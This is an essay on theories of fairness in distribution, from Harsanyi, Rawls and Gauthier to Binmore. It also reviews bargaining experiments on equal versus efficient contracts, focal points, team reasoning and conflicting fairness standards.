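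The three premises don't require w₁ and w₂ to be equal, so the theorem alone allows a w₁ large enough to give A the higher moral score. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the weights equal by assuming that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Karni and Weymark (2024) use a different impartiality axiom, for cases in which two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everybody else is indifferent. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* explains that Harsanyi saw no need for an extra assumption because he thought the observer's equal chance of being anyone already gave everyone the same weight.

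### A fair lottery, and what the sum measures

Peter Diamond (1967) objected to the premise that moral evaluation follows expected utility theory in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper. In his example, two people want the same indivisible good, which would benefit them equally. We can give it to one of them or toss a coin for it. The expected sum of utilities is the same either way, so on Harsanyi's view tossing the coin is no better. Diamond thought a fair-minded person might well prefer to toss it, since that gives each of them a chance.

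Harsanyi replied that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being the lucky person. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2009) traces the disagreement to that reply, which treats an accident of birth as equivalent to a chance somebody gets during their life. If the observer doesn't have to treat the two alike, the remaining axioms allow a formula that transforms each person's expected utility before averaging across people. If the transformation is the square root and the good is worth 1, giving the good directly to one person scores (√1 + √0)/2 = 0.5. The coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5 and scores √0.5, about 0.71.

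I find Diamond's case convincing, and the use of lotteries for school places and military drafts suggests that many others do too. It supports equal chances, though, not equal shares. It would favour a coin toss between (40, 120) and (120, 40) over imposing either, but it gives no direct reason to prefer (50, 50) to that toss.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different problem, which is that the utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles and may not measure how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility that is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total well-being as a pair with 10 and 0, but their utilities add up to about 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the unequal pair. Maximising the sum of such utilities therefore favours the worse-off, as the view called prioritarianism does.

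The theorem leads to utilitarianism only if utility rises in a straight line with well-being. A sure amount of well-being would then be as good for you as an even chance of twice that amount or none, and few people would see their own lives that way. Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that "twice as much well-being" had a definite meaning before decision theory supplied one. Similarly, "twice as big" could mean that a box has twice the volume of another or twice the side length, and neither reading is correct until we choose a measure. On her account, Harsanyi chose a reasonable measure, and the dispute with Sen and Weymark is about words.

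Even if she is right, anyone who accepts the theorem's premises, treats people impartially and would refuse a double-or-nothing gamble on their own well-being must also give extra weight to the worse-off when comparing different people. Calling the result utilitarian or prioritarian doesn't change which contract they should choose.

Harsanyi's theorems also extend badly to settings where people form their own probabilities, a weakness that Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress. Suppose party 1 is sure that it will rain, party 2 is sure that it won't, and they want to bet 40 points on it. Both expect to gain, so under the Pareto premise the bet is an improvement, although it only moves points from one to the other.

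### Rawls and the worst-off

John Rawls also asks what people would choose without knowing their place, but he gets a different answer. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people behind this "veil of ignorance" choose principles for the basic institutions of their society. Rawls gives them no probabilities, because they have no evidence for any, so they use the maximin rule, which compares options by their worst outcomes. For institutions, this rule becomes the difference principle, which ranks them by how the worst-off person fares. The maximin rule selects A from the two contracts.

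Harsanyi thinks maximin is far too cautious. He imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the person must stay in New York, however small the risk. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. He argues that relying on maximin amounts to treating the worst outcome as practically certain, and that nothing could justify this.

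Rawls thought maximin suited only unusual choices, in which people can't estimate probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and face some outcomes they could not accept. Those conditions might hold when people choose a constitution that could permit slavery, but they don't hold for a choice between £2 and £2.50. His argument therefore gives little support to contract A.

Harsanyi's medical example is harder to answer. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Under maximin, no gain to the better-off person, however large, can outweigh a loss to the worst-off, so (50, 50) ranks above (49, 12,000), a ranking few people would accept.

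Rawls also argues from the separateness of persons. You might reasonably go to the dentist today to avoid worse pain next month, because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls objected that utilitarians treat society as if it were one person. In his view, party 2's gain of 70 does nothing to compensate party 1 for losing 10.

That is true, but it applies equally to a move from B to A, where party 2 loses 70 points and party 1's gain of 10 doesn't make up for it. If we add nothing and only compare one person's loss with the other's, party 2 still has more to complain about under A than party 1 has under B. With only two people, this comparison always agrees with the total, because the total rises exactly when one person gains more than the other loses. In larger groups the two methods can disagree. If 100 people gain 1 point each and one person loses 70, the total rises, although nobody's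 gain comes close to that person's loss. The separateness of persons is therefore an argument against adding up many small gains to outweigh one large loss. To justify A, we also need the claim that the worse-off party's points matter more.

According to Harsanyi, Rawls also appealed to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi finds this appeal forced, because refusing someone a resource they never owned when another person needs it more doesn't use them as a means. If it did, ignoring a patient's urgent need for the sake of someone else's minor one would be a worse offence.

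*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* describes the result as a standoff. The argument for maximin isn't compelling, but the sum of everyone's utility is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise.

### The levelling-down objection

If equality is good in itself, replacing (40, 120) with (40, 40) makes the outcome better in one way, even though party 1 gains nothing and party 2 loses 80. Many people find it absurd that an outcome could be better in any way when it is better for nobody. Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection.

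Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one of the things they value. They can consider (40, 40) better in one respect but much worse overall, so they wouldn't choose it. The philosopher Larry Temkin also questioned the assumption behind the objection. He thought something is wrong when wicked people end up happier than good ones, even if no alternative would be better for anybody.

Prioritarians avoid the objection because they do not value equality for its own sake. They give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, and levelling down benefits nobody. The version of Rawls's principle that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person also avoids it. The worst-off person gets 40 in both (40, 120) and (40, 40), so (40, 120) ranks higher because party 2 gets more.

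Moving from B to A is not levelling down, because party 1 gains 10 points. The objection still helps to separate two reasons for choosing A, which are to raise party 1's points and to close the gap. If A gave each party only 41 points, the first reason would be much weaker, since party 1 would gain 1 point instead of 10. The second would be just as strong, since the gap would still fall from 80 points to zero.

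### Why a utilitarian may favour equal money

Utilitarians can also favour equal shares of money without valuing equality itself. An extra £100 usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. If two people with the same needs share a fixed sum, moving money from the one with more to the one with less raises total utility until they have equal amounts.

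Contract A's total is 60 points lower than B's, and a utilitarian has to weigh that loss. If each party's utility is the square root of their points, and neither has anything else, total utility is 14.1 under A and 17.3 under B. But A has the larger total utility if a point matters more than seven times as much to party 1 as to party 2. If a pound's value to a person is inversely proportional to their wealth, this happens when party 2 is more than about seven times as rich as party 1. A utilitarian would then choose A because party 1 is poorer, and would choose B if party 2 were the poorer one.

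The assumption that people have the same needs also matters. If an illness reduces the benefit someone gets from each pound, a utilitarian may give that person less money, while an egalitarian about well-being would give them more. So a preference for equal pay-outs doesn't show which moral theory somebody holds.

### Fairness as a bargain among people who know their places

Neither Harsanyi nor Rawls gives a selfish party 1 a reason to go along with the verdict. David Gauthier tried to supply one in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His bargainers know who they are and care only about their own utility. On his account, morality consists of the constraints that such people would rationally agree to. He argues that it is in their interest to be people who keep fair bargains, because others who can recognise this will cooperate with them.

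Gauthier's bargaining rule makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. With two parties it gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which favours B. He also restricts the disagreement point with a condition he calls the Lockean proviso. The proviso forbids people from improving their bargaining position by making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction.

A familiar problem with the theory is that even if people benefit from becoming the kind who keep agreements, it doesn't follow that they benefit from keeping a particular agreement when the time comes, especially one that nobody actually made. Gauthier replies that living by such terms makes society as much like a voluntary association as possible. This ideal is attractive, but it isn't obvious why a purely selfish person should share it.

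A more serious criticism is that the theory ties people's moral claims to their power. Suppose party 2 can gain 130 points by seizing party 1's land but at most 120 by cooperating, so it has nothing to gain from a bargain. On one reading, the proviso protects only those with whom we intend to cooperate, so party 1 has no claim against the seizure. If party 1 became more productive, and cooperation brought party 2 140 points, taking the land would become wrong. It is hard to believe that whether the seizure is wrong depends on those extra 20 points. Animals, future generations and people with severe disabilities may have little or nothing to offer, so it is difficult to justify any moral claims for them under the theory. Someone choosing behind a veil of ignorance, by contrast, has a reason to protect those with nothing to offer, because the chooser might turn out to be one of them.

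Gauthier expected people who cooperate successfully to come to care about one another, and perhaps they usually do. But that depends on human psychology and doesn't help anyone left out of the cooperation.

Ken Binmore starts from a similar picture of self-interested people and uses it to explain fairness. People who deal with each other repeatedly can settle into many stable patterns of behaviour, called equilibria, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. Our two parties might sign A every week, or B every week, or alternate, as long as each expects the other to walk away if the pattern breaks. Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved because they let groups settle on one of these patterns without fighting over it. He sees the thought experiment about not knowing your place as a stylised version of a practice people already had.

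In Binmore's models, the rule people end up with depends on enforcement. If something outside the parties can hold them to an agreement made behind the veil, they maximise a weighted sum of utilities, as Harsanyi recommends. If nothing can, whoever draws the worse place will demand a new draw, so only near-egalitarian agreements last. This would explain why party 1 can accept B under a binding contract but insist on A without one. The models also require people to compare utilities, and Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics would have little content if they couldn't.

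Binmore's account explains why people have fairness norms, but it would explain a stable caste system just as well. Someone who wants to condemn one needs a standard from outside his account.

### Value, tactic or convention

In *The Bedrock of Fairness*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses a dialogue between three people who find a pie in a forest to explore what people are doing when they call a division fair. Yancy says that a fair division is a third each. Zaire, who is hungry, says that fairness means half for him. Xannon wants a procedure everyone can accept and proposes averaging their three answers, which would give Zaire 14/36 and the others 11/36 each.

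Yancy objects that Xannon's procedure rewards greed. If Zaire had claimed the whole pie, the average would have given him five ninths. One reader suggested that the other two should match Zaire's demand. If each claims half, the average returns to a third each. Xannon and Yancy would then be overstating their claims to protect a division they think is fair.

Yancy also argues that agreement can't be what makes a division fair. In a society where men sell women like farm animals and nobody has imagined an alternative, everyone may accept the arrangement, but it is still unfair. Xannon wonders where fairness could exist if not in people's minds. Zaire thinks the word "fairness" is just a way to ask for more pie, but Xannon points out that moral appeals would hardly have evolved if they never moved anybody, and the dialogue ends with the dispute unresolved.

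Each position corresponds to a different reason for insisting on equal shares. Some people value equality and would give up some gain to get it. Others insist on it as a tactic, because someone who accepts 40 today may be offered 30 tomorrow. Others follow a convention, as drivers keep to one side of the road, and would happily follow a different one if everybody else did. The reasons can mix, and people who insisted on equality as a tactic may have come to value it sincerely after it worked for long enough.

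A secret choice should help to tell them apart. Suppose party 2 picks the contract, party 1 will never learn that there was a choice, and the two will never meet again. By choosing A, party 2 gives up 70 points and gains no tactical advantage, and there is nobody to coordinate with. Party 2 might still choose A out of habit, and Binmore has argued that people bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory. If so, the habit should fade as party 2 repeats the secret choice many times and sees that choosing A brings no benefit, whereas someone who values equality should keep choosing A.

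## What bargaining pairs agree on when equality lowers the total

Galeotti and colleagues offered 56 pairs of students at the University of East Anglia a choice between contract A, (50, 50), and contract B, (40, 120). Most pairs (33) signed B, which gave them 60 more points in total, but 18 pairs, almost a third, signed the equal contract. The other 5 pairs never agreed and got nothing.

This was one of 22 menus in an experiment with 112 subjects. Subjects changed partners from round to round and were party 1 in some rounds and party 2 in others. A pair had 120 seconds to send messages and click on contracts, and a contract became binding once both had clicked on it. Neither party had to move first, unlike the proposer in an ultimatum game, so only the contracts could put a party in a weaker position. At the end, the computer drew three rounds at random and subjects received their earnings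 from those.

Half of the menus had an equal contract and one unequal contract. The other half added the mirror image of the unequal contract, for example (120, 40) alongside A and B, so that either party could get the larger share.

### How much equality costs

The table gives the results, in rounded percentages, for the menus where the equal contract was Pareto-efficient. The third column shows how many points one party gains from the unequal contract for each point the other gives up.

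| Equal contract | Unequal contract | Gain per point lost | One unequal contract: equal / unequal / no deal | With its mirror image: equal / unequal / no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 80) | (40, 120) | 1 | 93 / 2 / 5 | 95 / 4 / 2 |
| (70, 70) | (40, 120) | 1.7 | 91 / 9 / 0 | 83 / 17 / 0 |
| (60, 60) | (40, 120) | 3 | 64 / 30 / 5 | 79 / 13 / 9 |
| (50, 50) | (40, 120) | 7 | 32 / 59 / 9 | 46 / 43 / 11 |
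| (50, 50) | (40, 70) | 2 | 61 / 36 / 4 | 71 / 27 / 2 |
| (50, 50) | (40, 240) | 19 | 30 / 61 / 9 | 36 / 51 / 13 |

On the menus with a mirror image, lowering the equal contract from 80 points each to 50 cut equal agreements from 95% to 46%. Pairs did not all switch at the same point, which suggests that they differed in how much they would give up for equality. (If everybody were selfish, the Nash solution would have all of them switch between 70 and 60 points, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have none of them switch.)

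Raising the larger share had a similar effect. With the equal contract fixed at (50, 50), equal agreements fell from 71% to 46% when the larger share rose from 70 points to 120, and to 36% when it rose to 240. The drop from 46% to 36% was not statistically significant. On the menus without a mirror image, doubling the larger share from 120 to 240 raised the number of pairs reaching unequal agreements from 33 to 34. Someone who gives the other party's points a weight between one twentieth and one eighth would choose A over (40, 120) but accept (40, 240), and few subjects seem to have been in that range.

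The gain per point lost predicts the agreements better than the ratio of the two totals does, but it doesn't explain all of them. Pairs chose (40, 120) over (60, 60) less often than they chose (40, 70) over (50, 50), although the gain per point lost was 3 in the first choice and only 2 in the second. The losing party gave up 20 points in the first choice and 10 in the second, so subjects may have cared about the size of the loss itself.

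Equal agreements stayed below 10% on all ten menus where the equal contract was not Pareto-efficient. On the mirror-image menus, lowering the equal contract from 50 points each to 40 cut equal agreements from 46% to 4%, because neither player now gained from choosing it over (40, 120) or (120, 40). When pairs had only (30, 30) and (40, 120) to choose from, all 56 took the unequal contract.

Other experiments have found people more committed to equality. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, report that a significant fraction of agreements divided the gains equally in highly unequal circumstances. Some of these agreements left someone worse off than they would have been with no deal.

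### The compromise effect

Adding (120, 40) to the menu of A and B raised the number of pairs who signed A from 18 to 26. This is unexpected under independence of irrelevant alternatives, because any pair who would pick A from all three contracts should also pick it from A and B alone. Apart from chance variation, the shorter menu should therefore produce at least as many equal agreements as the longer one. Across all the menus, the shorter ones produced fewer equal agreements than the longer ones, 35% against 40%.

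Galeotti and colleagues call this a compromise effect. With only A and B available, A is party 1's favourite, so party 1 concedes nothing by signing it. Once (120, 40) is also available, A becomes the middle option, because each party now has a favourite worth 120 points and gives up 70 of them by signing A. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, unlike the Nash solution, can accommodate this effect because it takes each party's best possible payoff into account.

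The evidence for the effect is fairly weak. The overall difference was only just significant, the difference for A and B was not significant on its own, and three of the eleven comparisons went the other way. By contrast, Navarro and Veszteg's bargaining data support independence of irrelevant alternatives, as does a 1975 experiment by Rudi Nydegger and Guillermo Owen, in which pairs split a dollar equally whether or not the rules capped one player at 60 cents. But that was an easy test, because splitting a dollar equally does not lower the total.

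In a follow-up, *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021) again found significant compromise effects, though these were harder to observe when an equal contract was available. Pairs are probably drawn to middle options, but the pull is modest and an equal contract can easily mask it.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Many pairs used rock, paper, scissors as a lottery. Both players typed their move in the chat at an agreed second, and the pair signed the winner's favourite contract. They did this in 25% of negotiations on menus containing mirror-image contracts and in 1.9% of the others. On the menu with (60, 60) and (40, 120), 30% of negotiations reached a standoff in which one player proposed the equal contract and the other proposed the unequal one, and no pair used the game to settle it.

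The average payoffs may explain this. A fair draw between (40, 120) and (120, 40) is worth an average of 80 points to each player, which is better than 60 or 50 points each for anyone who isn't very cautious. A fair draw between (60, 60) and (40, 120) is worth an average of 50 points to party 1 and 90 to party 2, so it gives them unequal prospects and leaves party 1 with less on average than the equal contract. Galeotti and colleagues conclude that bargainers accept a random draw to break a tie between symmetric contracts, but not as a general way to resolve conflicts.

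Pairs used the game more often as the equal contract got worse. The rate was 4% when the best equal contract was (80, 80), 29% when it was (50, 50), and 40% when it was (40, 40).

Losers almost always accepted the result of the draw, although nothing bound them to it. Binmore's models predict that without enforcement, whoever draws the worse place will demand a new draw. The loser could have held out for (50, 50), but would have gained only another 10 points, or 50p, and a quarrel might have used up the remaining time. People may be less willing to accept a loss when the stakes are larger, such as a house or a salary.

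About 47% of the unequal agreements on the mirror-image menus came from rock-paper-scissors, so many of the pairs with unequal payoffs in the table had first insisted on equal chances. The lottery gave these pairs both the largest total and a form of equality, which party 1 and party 2 can't get from A and B alone.

### Focal points

Pairs may also settle on an agreement because each player expects the other to see it as the obvious one. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an agreement a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, two army commanders who want to avoid a battle both stop at a river because it stands out. One side may get more land, but neither commander has a better way to predict where the other will stop.

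An equal split often stands out too, which makes it hard to interpret. A pair might sign (50, 50) because they like equality or because each expects the other to propose it. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, so recommend studying cues that have no value in themselves. They describe a 1992 experiment by Judith Mehta and colleagues in which two players each held four cards from a shuffled set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and the players had to claim shares of it without talking. The random deal changed what players thought they could ask for. When each held two aces, 95% claimed £5. When one held a single ace and the other held three, only about half of the players claimed £5, and a third of those with one ace claimed just £2.50.

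Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested such cues in live bargaining with 312 subjects. Each pair saw an on-screen grid containing discs marked with their values in pounds. Each player had a square on the grid called a base. For 90 seconds, the players could click discs to claim or release them and see each other's claims, but couldn't type messages. If both were still claiming the same disc at the end, both got nothing.

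With a £6 disc near one base and a £5 disc near the other, almost every pair divided the discs one each. In one set of sessions, each player took the nearer disc in 58% of pairs and the farther disc in 39%. In a later set, the figures were 69% and 27%. The discs' positions affected who got the extra pound, but they did not lead pairs to accept a needlessly unequal division. When the positions suggested £8 for one player and £3 for the other, and £6 and £5 was also possible, none of the 72 pairs took the suggested division. Cues that pointed to an equal but wasteful division did not make it more popular either.

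The same experiment supports the finding that bargainers avoid waste. With discs worth £4, £3 and £4, a pair could take £4 each and leave the £3 disc, or divide everything into £7 and £4. When all the discs were equally far from both bases, 66 of 84 pairs divided everything and only 6 left the £3 disc. But leaving the disc benefits nobody, whereas in the choice between A and B, the person who accepts inequality gets less than they would from the equal option.

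Without chat, pairs couldn't play rock-paper-scissors. Some players accepted the smaller share within the first 30 seconds, while others held out until the deadline. In one game with three £5 discs, 57 of 84 pairs had not agreed after a minute, and about seven in eight players in those pairs were claiming exactly £10. Most then gave way in the last few seconds.

Isoni and colleagues suggest that players tolerated unequal outcomes because the rules gave both the same opportunity to claim the larger share. They contrast this with a game by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe in which the players' opportunities differed, and 22 of 48 pairs chose (45, 45) while 19 chose (46, 75), although the unequal division was better for both players. But unequal opportunities can't fully explain why pairs chose equality, because in the experiment by Galeotti and colleagues, 52 of 56 pairs chose (60, 120)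 over (50, 50) even though party 1 had no chance of getting the 120.

### Asking what "we" should do

A player who accepts the smaller share because the discs suggest that split seems to be thinking about the pair's problem as well as their own. Schelling's followers have developed this idea into the theory of team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will probably do?", and then does their part.

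The two questions usually lead to the same behaviour, so Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025) changed the rules to distinguish between them in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*. Their 100 participants played 24 games in which they claimed discs simultaneously, without communication or feedback. Under the new rules, a player earned the value of every disc that only they had claimed, and neither player earned anything from a disc that both had claimed.

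Suppose there are two £5 discs. Claiming both can never earn you less than claiming one. If the other player claims the left disc, you get £5 from the right one whether or not you also claim the left, and if the other player claims nothing, claiming both gets you £10. So someone who asks "what should I do?" claims both. If both players think this way, neither gets anything. Someone who asks "what should we do?" will see that each player should claim one disc.

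In this game, 51 participants claimed one disc and 49 claimed both. Across all 24 games, the share who claimed everything ranged from 35% to 63%, and it exceeded half in only four games. It was highest when the discs were worth £10 and £1, where any efficient division leaves one player with a very small share. Participants tended to behave the same way from game to game. Of the 100 participants, 45 claimed one of the two most nearly equal shares in more than half of their games, and 41 claimed everything in more than half.

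Position helped the team reasoners coordinate. When one £5 disc lay near each base, players who claimed a single disc coordinated as well as they would have if 85% of them had taken the nearer one, but when both discs lay in the middle, they did no better than chance. Players also showed a little politeness. With a £6 disc and a £5 disc in the middle, 31 players claimed only the £5 disc and 19 claimed only the £6 one.

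Inequity aversion doesn't explain these results well. Suppose the discs are worth £8 and £3, and you expect the other player to take the £8. If you dislike being behind, you can claim both discs. That destroys the £8 at no cost to you and leaves you £3 ahead instead of £5 behind. Players who claimed only the smaller disc left the larger one for the other player instead.

However, ordinary generosity could explain them. Leaving a disc unclaimed gives the other player a chance to earn from it, and costs you nothing if you expect them to take it. The experiment is better evidence that many people don't simply maximise their own earnings than it is of which other motive they have.

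In these games it is also fairly easy to see that the team's best plan is to claim every disc exactly once and divide the value as evenly as possible. With contracts A and B, no plan is as easy to identify as the best one. Two people who both ask what they should do together can sincerely disagree, with one answering A and the other B.

### Why party 1 signs the unequal contract

Party 2 would want B whether they were selfish or wanted the largest total, so we can infer little about their motives from their choice. It is more informative to ask why 33 people in the position of party 1 signed a contract that gave them 10 points less than A.

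Participants in the role of party 1 may have signed B because they cared about the 70 points that party 2 would gain, or because party 2 would not agree to anything else and 40 points are better than none. In any case, signing B cost party 1 only about 7p on average, since ten points were worth 50p and each round had a 3 in 22 chance of counting for payment.

Galeotti and colleagues had two assistants code the chat messages. This menu had the highest rate of arguments from costs and benefits, such as "I gain more than you lose", which appeared in 39% of the negotiations. Party 1 proposed B from the outset in only about 9%, or roughly 5 of 56 pairs, so party 2 usually had to argue or hold out for B before party 1 accepted it. Party 1 may have been persuaded by the argument about the total, or may just have wanted to avoid ending with nothing.

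Party 1 might also have expected the favour back. In about 24% of the negotiations over A and B, again the highest rate on any menu, somebody mentioned past or future rounds, a general rule for all rounds, or karma. Subjects switched between the two roles, so even a selfish subject who expected to be party 2 half the time would earn more if everyone always signed B. This is close to Harsanyi's choice behind a veil, except that subjects actually take both roles.

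Galeotti and colleagues doubt that such thinking had much effect, because subjects kept changing partners, which made it difficult to reward or punish a particular person for an earlier round. They add that if subjects had followed one rule throughout, the rate of equal agreements would have been about the same on every menu. This is a good argument against everybody having followed a rule like "always pick the largest total", but it doesn't rule out a looser habit of giving way when they would lose little and the other person would gain a lot.

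The results limit how much most of the subjects could have disliked being behind. When the alternative to (50, 50) was (40, 240), 34 of 56 pairs agreed to the alternative. Party 1 could have refused and left both with nothing, and would have preferred to if being behind bothered them enough to subtract more than a fifth of the 200-point gap, or 40 points, from their own payoff. Galeotti and colleagues conclude that bargainers cared mainly about their own earnings, possibly somewhat about their partner's, and less about equality.

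We can't tell from the agreements alone how common each motive was, because the estimates depend on how we think selfish people bargain. Suppose that selfish and inequity-averse people always settle on the equal contract when the menu includes an unequal contract and its mirror image, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution implies. Then the 51% of pairs who chose (40, 240) or its mirror image must each have included someone who cared about the other's earnings, which means at least 29% of subjects did. If selfish people instead choose an unequal contract, as the Nash solution implies, then the 71% of pairs who chose (50, 50) over (40, 70) and its mirror image probably each included someone who disliked inequality, which would mean at least 46% of subjects did.

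Comparing two menus gives a better idea of how much people cared about the other party. When the choice was between (40, 40) and (40, 120), party 1 could give party 2 an extra 80 points without losing any. Party 1 proposed this from the outset in 33% of negotiations, and 52 of 56 pairs agreed on it. With A and B, giving party 2 an extra 70 points meant losing 10, and party 1 proposed B from the outset in 9% of negotiations. Some of those who did not propose B at the outset may have been willing to accept it but wanted to try for A first.

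## Why talks fail when each side has a different idea of fairness

Five of the 56 pairs who bargained over contracts A and B got nothing. If party 1 believes in equal shares and party 2 believes in the largest total, each can easily mistake the other's principle for greed. Party 1 sees someone who insists on (40, 120) to get three times as much, while party 2 sees someone who insists on (50, 50) and would destroy 60 points to gain 10. Each then waits for the other to give way, and the deadline may pass before either does.

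Starting in 1979, the economist Alvin Roth and several colleagues studied this kind of conflict by giving pairs of people something they could split equally in two different ways.

### Equal tickets or equal money

In these experiments, two players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives a player a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes can differ. If the players don't agree in time, neither wins anything.

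*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) explains why the players bargain over lottery tickets. Attitudes to risk affect choices only when there are three or more possible outcomes, and here each player either wins the prize or doesn't. A player's utility is therefore their number of tickets. The Nash solution gives each player 50 tickets, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

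With prizes of $20 and $5, 50 tickets each are worth $10 on average to one player and $2.50 to the other. Giving 20 tickets to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player is worth $4 to each. Equal tickets and equal expected money are both forms of equality, and each favours a different player. (The largest expected total would require giving all 100 tickets to the $20 player, which the $5 player has no reason to accept.)

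In the first experiment, by Roth and Michael Malouf, players who knew only their own prize nearly always agreed on about 50 tickets each. When both players knew both prizes and the prizes differed, some agreements clustered around equal tickets and others around equal expected money.

A follow-up in 1981 stated the prizes in chips, and some players knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. The player with the smaller chip prize could have argued for equal expected chips, just as players with smaller money prizes had argued for equal expected money. But *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that these pairs still tended to split the tickets equally. Roth concludes that being able to calculate an equal split isn't enough to support a demand. Both players must also see the demand as credible, and they apparently didn't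 see equal chips that way.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied who knew what. One player always had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. In half of the conditions the instructions told both players who would know both prizes. In the other half, each player heard only that the other might or might not know. Stanford University's *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on the experiments, gives the share of pairs that failed to agree:

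| Who knows both prizes | Players know who knows what | Players don't know who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

Players commonly agreed on equal expected money only when the $5 player knew both prizes. That player stood to gain from equal expected money, but had to know both prizes to bring it up. When only the $20 player knew them, agreements stayed around 50 tickets each.

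Adding a second standard of fairness raised the failure rate mainly when players were also unsure what the other knew. In that case, shown in the second column, failure rates rose from 8% and 17% when the $5 player didn't know the other prize to 33% and 26% when they did. In the first column they changed little, from 14% and 20% to 19% and 17%.

In the 33% condition, for example, the $5 player knows that the other prize is $20 and asks for most of the tickets. The $20 player can't check that the other prize is only $5 and may honestly doubt it. But the $5 player doesn't know that the $20 player lacks this information, so the doubt may look like a bargaining ploy.

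Holding out for more tickets brought no overall gain in the second column. Roth reports that $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they agreed, but the extra failures cancelled the gain. For example, if 8% of pairs fail to agree and the rest split the tickets equally, a player averages 46 tickets. If 33% fail, that player needs about 69 tickets in each successful deal to match that average. Holding out wasn't obviously foolish, since players who asked for more did about as well as those who didn't.

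### Two standards and a deadline

Roth's later chapter, *Toward a focal-point theory of bargaining* (1985), treats credible opening positions as focal points and models how players coordinate between two of them. A small model of this kind shows why the distance between the standards matters.

Suppose each player either insists on their preferred division or gives way. If both insist, they get nothing. If both give way, they meet in the middle, with 35 tickets for the $20 player and 65 for the $5 player. Each should insist if sure the other will give way, and give way if sure the other will insist. In one equilibrium, neither can predict the other's choice. The $20 player insists 23% of the time and the $5 player 43%, so both insist in about 10% of negotiations. If the $5 player preferred a 60/40 division instead of 80/20, that share would fall to about 1%.

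Actual failure rates were higher than 10%. Some pairs failed to agree even when the only standard either side could argue for was an equal split of the tickets, so conflicting standards explain only part of the failures.

Roth and Schoumaker suggest that experience can create players' expectations. They gave one player a $40 prize and the other a $10 prize and had them play 25 games. In the first 15, players thought they were bargaining with other people but faced a computer. For one group, the computer let $10 players have up to 80% of the tickets and made $40 players settle for 20% to 25%. For another, it steered both towards an equal division. The players then bargained with others in their own group and could see each other's recent results.

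Groups with different histories reached different agreements, although the prizes and rules were the same. A player who has always received 80% of the tickets has good reason to demand 80% again, and an opponent who can see that history has good reason to concede it. If someone from the first group met someone from the second, each would have evidence from 15 games that their own demand was normal.

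Players also added to the risk of failure by settling late. In 1988, Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found that agreements in these experiments clustered just before the deadline. The pattern was much the same across the experiments, so what players knew about the prizes affected the terms and the failure rate more than it affected the timing.

Each player had reason to wait, because delay carried no penalty before the deadline and a player who conceded early gave up the chance that the other would concede first. But to accept an offer in these experiments, a player had to send back an identical proposal, so two players who were both willing to compromise in the last few seconds could still run out of time.

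### Self-serving judgements of fairness

So far, each player has had a clear standard that favoured them, but people can also disagree about what is fair when they start from the same evidence. In a 1979 study by David Messick and Keith Sentis, people imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. When they imagined working the ten hours themselves, they thought on average that $35.24 was fair pay. When the other person had worked the ten hours, the average was $30.29.

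Equal hourly pay would give the person who had worked longer $35.71, while an equal split would give that person $25. Both ideas are defensible, so people could favour the one that suited them better without lying.

Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, studied the same tendency in a legal dispute. Their subjects read the file of a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. A random draw made one member of each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded from the same file, with a small bonus for accuracy, and wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. Pairs that failed to settle paid legal costs, and the judge's award applied.

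Plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 more than defendants did, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. Both sides gave these figures privately and could earn a bonus for accurate guesses, so they were probably not posturing. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

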